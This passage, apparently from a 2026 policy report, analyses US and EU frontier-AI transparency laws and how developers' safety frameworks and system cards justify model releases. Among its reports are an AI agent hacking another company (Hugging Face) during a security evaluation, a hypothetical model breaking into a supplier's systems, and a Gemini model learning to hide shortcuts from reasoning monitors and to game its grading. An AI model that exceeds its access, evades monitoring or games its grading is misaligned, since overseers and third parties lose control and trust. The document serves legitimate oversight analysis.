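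Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the whole act. The advocacy group argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text largely supports this claim, since it lets the state receive documents and sue over violations but does not set up routine inspections. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though one release could involve several violations.

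### What Illinois adds

From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including whether they followed their own frameworks. SB 1047 and an earlier version of New York's bill also included an annual audit, but New York's lawmakers dropped the clause.

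The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without making copies or taking notes.

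The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It also lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, which covers part of what Staufer and colleagues wanted in an audit card. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state gets the redacted copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider to read everything.

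The Illinois act requires a narrower audit than the examination of model risks and mitigations described in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell. An auditor can report that a company skipped a test its framework required, but need not say whether the test was adequate or the threshold too high. A developer with a lenient framework could therefore receive a clean report every year. Still, the audit addresses the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53, because someone outside the company will check its compliance without waiting for a scandal.

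Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies. California and New York allow developers to follow an equivalent federal law on incident reporting instead of the state's rules. Illinois does too, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to meet these duties. A developer that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies.

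Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines risk tiers and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy. Each update to the framework must include a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. The American states also require a justification for changes, but a changelog makes it harder for a developer to explain one change and leave out another.

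The developer also sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. It can send the report shortly afterwards if it has a good reason for the delay and provides an interim report. The model report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and how the developer intends the model to behave. Alan Chan examines this last requirement in a 2026 policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation.

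The Code requires developers to explain much more of the reasoning behind a release than the state laws do. They must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how large their safety margins are, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

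Developers can give most of this information to the AI Office without publishing it. The Code calls for them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information from these summaries, along with details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary of a model report needs to include only a high-level description of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

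About two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act's duties for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later, four months ago. It can request information, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than any of the American penalties.

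A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Lidiard and colleagues note in a 2026 study for GovAI that frontier companies have sometimes delayed releasing new models in the EU and the UK, or never released them there.

### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose a company called Northgate, with $2 billion in annual revenue, releases a model in all four places in March 2028, under the rules as they now stand. Northgate has signed the European Code. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and its staff have used the model since December. In tests, novices using the model completed 28% of the steps needed to make a biological weapon. In January, Northgate raised the limit in its framework from 20% to 30%. An outside tester had five days with the model, and Northgate's head of biosecurity opposed the release. In February, during a security test, the model broke into a supplier's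 computers and caused $200,000 of damage. The model also writes weaker reference letters for women than for men.

These are the facts that Northgate would have to make public:

| What happened | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices completed 28% of the steps | A summary of the result | A summary of the result | A machine-readable summary | At most a high-level description |
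| Northgate raised its limit | The new framework and a justification | Same as California | Same as California | Only if it belongs in a published summary |
| The outside tester had five days | The extent of the tester's involvement, perhaps without the number of days | Same as California | Same as California | Only if it belongs in a published summary |
| The head of biosecurity objected | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
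| The model broke into a supplier's computers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing at release; the audit might mention it if Northgate broke its framework | Nothing |
| The model wrote weaker letters for women | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI Office would know far more than the public. In its model report, Northgate would have to explain why it considers 28% acceptable and justify a safety margin of only two percentage points. The changelog would show the old limit beside the new one. Northgate would probably also have to report the break-in, since the Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Code doesn't specifically require disclosure of the biosecurity chief's objection, although an honest account of how the company made the decision might include it.

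Americans, by contrast, could learn about the higher limit from Northgate's website, and so could Europeans, because anyone can read a document published there to comply with California law. Each additional law therefore helps the public only where it requires something the others don't. At release, New York's law adds little beyond a possibly more detailed framework and Northgate's name on a public list of developers that have filed ownership and contact details with the state. Illinois's law adds the audit, but the auditor would have no reason to criticise the higher limit if Northgate had announced and justified it on time.

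None of the four would cover the reference letters. The European Code mentions discriminatory bias among the tendencies a developer should consider when identifying systemic risks, but it does not require any particular bias test or the publication of results.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

The break-in at Northgate's supplier resembles a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so during a security evaluation for which OpenAI had insufficient safeguards, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

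California officials said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The definition of a critical safety incident makes this easy to understand. It covers:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, without authorisation, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
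- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

A hack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can be a reportable incident only if the model deceives its developer, and a model can break into another company without doing that. New York and Illinois copied this definition, so their 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference.

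SB 53 is meant to give the state early warning, but it mostly covers incidents in which people have already been hurt, and safety regulators learn a great deal from near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, but the brief points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

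Broader reporting would bring more reports of trivial events, as Bommasani and colleagues warned when they recommended a short list of reportable harms. But an AI agent breaking into another company's systems is not trivial, and lawmakers could require reports of such break-ins without requiring reports of every failed test. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

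SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so an incident too small to report under the act can still lead to a lawsuit. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack.

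### Consumer protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act without a frontier AI law, because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In early October 2026, Duball noted press reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims applies whether or not a developer meets the frontier laws' thresholds of 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue, and its investigators can subpoena internal records that no transparency report would contain. If a company advertised a safeguard it had switched off, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. In principle, the same applies to a false claim that a model is unbiased, which the frontier laws would not cover.

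Consumer protection law mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and it does not tell developers what to publish before a release. The public may learn little unless the agency brings a case. The law may even discourage disclosure, since a company that makes no specific safety claims gives investigators less to call deceptive. The frontier laws reduce that incentive by requiring large developers to make some disclosures, and they protect statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

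### Early assessments

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in the autumn of 2026 and broadly approved of them. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument is strong for test methods, which can become obsolete within months, but weaker for other disclosures. For example, a rule requiring developers to name the version they tested would not go out of date.

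*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, who co-wrote the California report, treats SB 53 chiefly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It calls the law a critical first step and says that much depends on how California implements it, including which companies the law covers, how detailed the state expects frameworks to be and how it sorts incident reports. It recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

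The Hugging Face case supports the report's concern about incidents, because a law designed to gather evidence did not require anyone to report one of the most informative events of its first year. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a direct stake in the law: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works for the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves show that companies, regulators and independent reviewers all recruit from the same small pool of experts, but they do not discredit the report.

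Neither assessment provides much evidence yet on whether the laws make releases safer, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, the first anonymised incident report is still to come, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect.

Matias and Zhang point out that dangerous systems need not be frontier models, a problem that better implementation of these laws would not solve. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions by January 1, 2027, but it must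 keep them focused on the frontier, so its review is unlikely to bring such models under the law.

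## How developers' own documents explain a release

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, so the law is only as strict as each company's framework. A company sets out in its framework what should happen before a release, then reports what did happen in a system card or model card. An outsider has to read the two together to understand a release decision.

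### The three main frameworks

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was last updated on April 15, 2025. The table compares their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, a danger all three companies track. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

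| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated AI research, autonomy, cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Threshold for AI research | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | "High": the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
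| What must follow | A public account of how the model changes the company's risk analysis | At High, safeguards suited to the danger; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A safety case, approved before broad deployment |
| Who decides | Company management | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who can override | No outside veto, though a trust can demand an outside review | The board of directors | No outside veto |

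The list of dangers for Anthropic follows *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a public set of notes on the policy.

A company could pass OpenAI's threshold well before Anthropic's. OpenAI's High level concerns what a model adds to each researcher's work, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI as a whole improves. In April Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet its threshold. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same scarce chips to run their experiments, so progress can speed up much less than productivity does. All three companies define their thresholds in words and give no test score that would determine whether a model has met them.

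OpenAI attaches the firmest consequences to crossing a threshold. If a model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for that level, the company must halt further development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally made a similar commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It now relies on regular Risk Reports about all its deployed models, and publishes a further analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report. Anthropic says it may still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this is not a commitment that readers can hold it to.

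People inside the company make the decision in each case. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises leadership, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework. Leadership can reject the advice, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve the safety case, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A critical analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the governance section as thin and the framework as reliant on internal judgement.

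Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Such a review could expose a weak judgement, but Anthropic's published log of changes lists no power to stop a release.

A company can also change its release requirements in response to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Withholding a model may do little good once an equally dangerous one is on the market. But if every developer reserves this exception, the least careful developer can lower the standard for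 all, and readers cannot tell in advance which conditions will still apply at the next release.

It is also unclear how much of a framework is legally enforceable. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the European Code. The company describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the newer document is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI is legally required to follow it, but perhaps not to maintain the additional practices.

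### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version that predates Google's April update, lists twelve published frameworks. Nine of them come from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. None comes from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu, a Beijing company, was among those that promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

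Meta's documents have become more substantial. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 with a short model card that safety experts criticised. It has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report for a newer model, Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines that report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did something in August 2025 that the three larger frameworks avoid: it gave numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. Anyone can see that a result of 7% would break that rule. The company chooses the requests, however, and a model that refuses xAI's questions may still answer an attacker's. xAI also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, so a precise criterion can be a very lenient one.

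Chinese developers mostly describe their models in technical papers that cover design, training and test scores, and they often publish these with the weights. DeepSeek did include safety tests in its *Nature* paper on R1, published in September 2025. But it had released the weights eight months earlier, so readers could not tell from those results what condition the model had met before release.

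### One claim in the Fable 5.2 card

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a useful standard for system cards. An outside reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and some account of residual risk. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026, only partly meets that standard.

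One claim is that the model does not cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 concerns known ones). MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for the previous model, explains that CB-2 concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise such a weapon requires. Anthropic therefore looks at whether the model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

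For one test, teams of participants worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths, a group of metals. Anthropic presumably chose them as safe substitutes for weapons work. Graders then scored the teams' reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

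- A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 thought so.
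- The model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were.

Fifteen eight-hour working days come to 120 hours, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams about 7.5 times as fast. That sounds like a meaningful acceleration of experts, but the plans were not very feasible, and a team gains little by quickly writing a plan that would fail. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to the plans' poor quality than to the time saved. This is defensible, and Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion, but he points out that readers need to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

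The teams also reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to its products and tools, and not necessarily to the model's abilities. If better tools would have produced better reports, the test understated what a determined group could do with the same model.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2, so it could release the model under its existing arrangements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these arrangements. Fable is again available to everyone, with the stronger safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research or defensive security work can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

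| Step | What Anthropic disclosed | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model must not replace very rare expertise | How much help would count as replacing it |
| Test | Teams worked on two scenarios for up to 16 hours | Whether success in these scenarios predicts success with a weapon |
| Result | Scores, time estimates and participants' opinions | The reports themselves and the graders' reasons |
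| Judgement | The model is below CB-2 | What result would have put it above |
| Safeguard | Filters on Fable, vetting for Mythos | Whether the vetting would catch a malicious applicant |
| Residual risk | Low enough, in Anthropic's view, for release | The size of the risk, because few outsiders can test the model without its filters |
| Decision | General release of Fable, restricted release of Mythos | What objections staff raised, and how management answered them |

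Anthropic has good reason to withhold the reports, since they might help someone make a weapon and publishing them would be irresponsible. Its failure to say which result would decide its judgement is harder to justify. Without telling an attacker anything useful, it could have written before the test, for example, that it would treat the model as above the threshold if any report scored 6 or more for feasibility.

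### The same judgement at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-2 is its Critical threshold for biology. A model meets it if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, it rated both High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, and that only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

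OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is easier to follow at the judgement step because OpenAI sorts its biology tests into three sections: those used to assess the High level, those used to assess the Critical level, and those included for information. Readers at least know which results bore on the decision. Anthropic similarly sorted the automated tests in its Mythos Preview card by CB-1 and CB-2.

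In its broader safety claims, OpenAI often compares a new model with an earlier one. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios and said it also refused fewer harmless requests. Such comparisons are useful, but a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release, particularly if it is also far more capable.

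Google explains its releases in short model cards and separate safety reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses each danger in the framework and concludes that the model had not reached any critical capability level, Google's term for a capability threshold. It reached this conclusion for weapons because the model's information was accurate and occasionally usable but generally not new or complete enough to give much help to attackers with low to medium resources. As with CB-2, the decision depended on a verbal judgement ("enough"), and readers could not see how close the model had come to the threshold.

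*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on October 13, 2026, describes a mistake in training. Google reads the reasoning that its models write before answering, partly to catch them taking improper shortcuts. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning, and the model learned to take some shortcuts without mentioning them. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while the shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement.

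Training of this kind can make a model's reasoning look safer while its behaviour stays the same or gets worse, which matters for every developer that cites such reasoning as evidence of safety. Google had no obvious commercial reason to publish the error, and other developers can learn from it. The company also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Neither finding shows whether Argon could help someone build a weapon, so neither can replace the judgement that Anthropic and OpenAI made about biology.

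### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, was the company's first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. *Overview*, a public guide to the card, notes that it was also the first to apply version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The guide highlights that Mythos Preview behaved better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure, yet Anthropic thought it posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had made. Its rate of destructive actions, for example, fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations before. Both findings can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, so its rare failures can do more damage.

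Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking, though Anthropic's framework did not require this restriction. OpenAI faced a similar problem four months later but handled it through its framework. On August 7 it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) about Astra, a model not yet released. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities.

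OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on September 1 and confirmed the rating. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI planned to offer its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

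The public therefore knew about the danger 27 days before the release, which gave regulators and security teams time to ask questions before launch. A system card published on launch day does not give them that time. Advance notice also carries a risk, since thieves and rival governments can learn from it which model is worth stealing. OpenAI judged the risk acceptable, and its example makes it harder for other developers to argue that they can only disclose a threshold after launch. The early disclosure does not show that the safeguards were adequate, which depends on tests that OpenAI mostly ran itself.

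### Fable 5 and its corrected card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 with a system card. Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, lists the card at 319 pages. Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 under the US export-control directive. The card stayed online, and Anthropic added a notice to the launch announcement.

The card was of little help in understanding the suspension, because it set out Anthropic's case for the release and the government had published no detailed case against it.

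The launch documents also show how easily claims about two versions of a model can be conflated. In its announcement, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It then inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. The inference is reasonable, but Fable's additional filters change what users receive, and the announcement gives no separate result for Fable.

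Two days after the launch, Anthropic published a list of corrections to the card. Figures in three sections had been labelled Mythos instead of Fable. The company also corrected the effort setting at which Fable had done best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from "max" to "high", and credited an outside organisation, CAIS, for its contribution to a CB-1 test. None of these errors changes the case for release, but the mislabelled figures matter because the two versions have different safeguards. A dated list also lets readers check whether something they relied on was wrong, which they can't do when a company silently replaces a file.

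### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic made another unusual disclosure to investors on November 10, 2026, in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the US public. Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected.

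In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but conceded in its policy log that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so that its safety case would not depend on those assessments alone.

One day before the S-1, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 without declaring in the system card that the corresponding threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz strongly objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate does not settle the dispute, because METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024. The card and the filing are also compatible if the card described what the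 current model had done and the filing described what the company foresaw. But someone who read only the card would have missed the company's forecast, which was the more important news.

A threshold based on expectations gives a company time to prepare, which is valuable when safeguards take months to build. But outsiders would find it very hard to check, because the company holds the forecasts and the internal data behind them. Anthropic has some reason to be accurate in its filing, since investors can sue over materially misleading statements in an S-1. Investors might also like to hear that the company's research is speeding up, so the admission could help attract them. Anthropic's statement is therefore better evidence that management takes the acceleration seriously than of its size.

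### When the documents appear

In 2025, developers released several important models without safety documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. A short card followed about three weeks later. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its model card until August.

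Companies have been more punctual in 2026, with one possible exception:

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026, to selected organisations | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Same day, corrected June 11 |
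| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Same day, after notices on August 7 and September 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | Not in Google's index on November 23 |

The exception is Gemini 4 Neon. On November 23, five days after Google released Neon, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, had an entry for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Neon or for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had been available to selected users since October. Google may have documented these models elsewhere, or the index may have been out of date, but a customer who looked in the obvious place would have found nothing about the newest models.

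California's SB 53 has required a transparency report by the day of release since January 2026, which probably explains some of the improvement. It cannot explain all of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI usually published cards on launch day before any law required it. The GPT-4.1 case also shows why the legal definition of a frontier model matters. A developer that uses its own definition can exempt a release by stating that the model is not frontier, whereas SB 53 defines the term by a fixed amount of computing power.

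Smaller updates are now the harder problem. In 2025 Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, warned that this might leave out specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the model they came from. OpenAI documents many such versions in addenda. Its *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. This avoids repetition, but readers must work out which of the original results still apply.

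The way people use a model can change too. On September 29, almost four weeks after launch, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. An agent that works all day without supervision has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that only answers questions. A customer who read the card only on launch day would have missed the appendix.

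Readers usually learn how a developer used a model internally only after the internal period is over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6.2 both have sections on internal use, and Anthropic describes how Fable 5.2 behaved during pilot use. These sections improve on the cards of a few years ago, but they are published too late to inform the public during the internal period. OpenAI's notice of August 7 was a rare exception, telling the public about a dangerous ability while only the company and its testers had the model. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 mentions that, before the release, the model had already helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

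## Studies that score safety documents and track their revision

A close reading of one system card can show where its argument is incomplete, but comparing companies, or one company's disclosures over time, requires more documents. Researchers have tried to make both comparisons by scoring many companies' documents against a fixed list of criteria. Most of these studies score the documents as they stood on one date, but a study from September 2026 follows individual promises from one version of a safety framework to the next.

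### The 2025 transparency index

For the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. Two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

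The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies did comparatively well on release, earning 69% of the points in that group on average. Some of those points were easy to earn, since every company had terms of use and a change log. Seven of the 13 disclosed the stages of a release, and seven disclosed risk thresholds, meaning the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable, calls for extra screening or permits normal use. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only three showed how well their mitigations worked. So more companies disclosed thresholds than disclosed the evidence a reader would need to apply them. The index also gives a single point for thresholds, so it cannot distinguish an exact threshold from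 a loose one that still qualifies.

IBM's score of 95 also needs careful interpretation, because a company can earn most of the 100 points by disclosing facts about its data, energy use, customers and usage rules. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a tenth of the training cost at which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied. IBM has shown that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but it had far fewer dangerous capabilities to explain than Anthropic or OpenAI.

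### How far transparency really fell

Some of the drop from 58 to 40 comes from changes in the index. For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. They made several indicators stricter. For example, a company no longer earns a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation".

The companies changed too. Nine of the 13 had also been in the 2024 edition, and they averaged about 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average. Wan and colleagues report the change in score for eight of the nine returning companies. The average was a fall of just under six points, about a third of the fall in the overall average. It combines large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and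 Mistral lost 37.

Scores also depend on whether companies prepare their own reports. In 2024 all 14 companies did. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Reports that companies prepared scored about twice as high as the others. One reason is that a company filling in the form can disclose facts that no outsider could have found, such as its organisation chart. But secretive companies are probably also less willing to fill in forms. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether the weights are open. Participating companies averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, so the chance to disclose new facts in the form does not explain the whole gap. Mistral's fall is especially hard to interpret, because the company stopped submitting a report and switched from an open-weight flagship model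 to a closed one in the same period.

Better evidence of decline comes from specific information that companies once published and later withheld. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. The o3 system card, published two years later, contained much less on the subject. These cases don't depend on the scoring, and they make it likely that several large developers became more secretive, though by less than the 18-point drop suggests.

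### Scoring the frameworks

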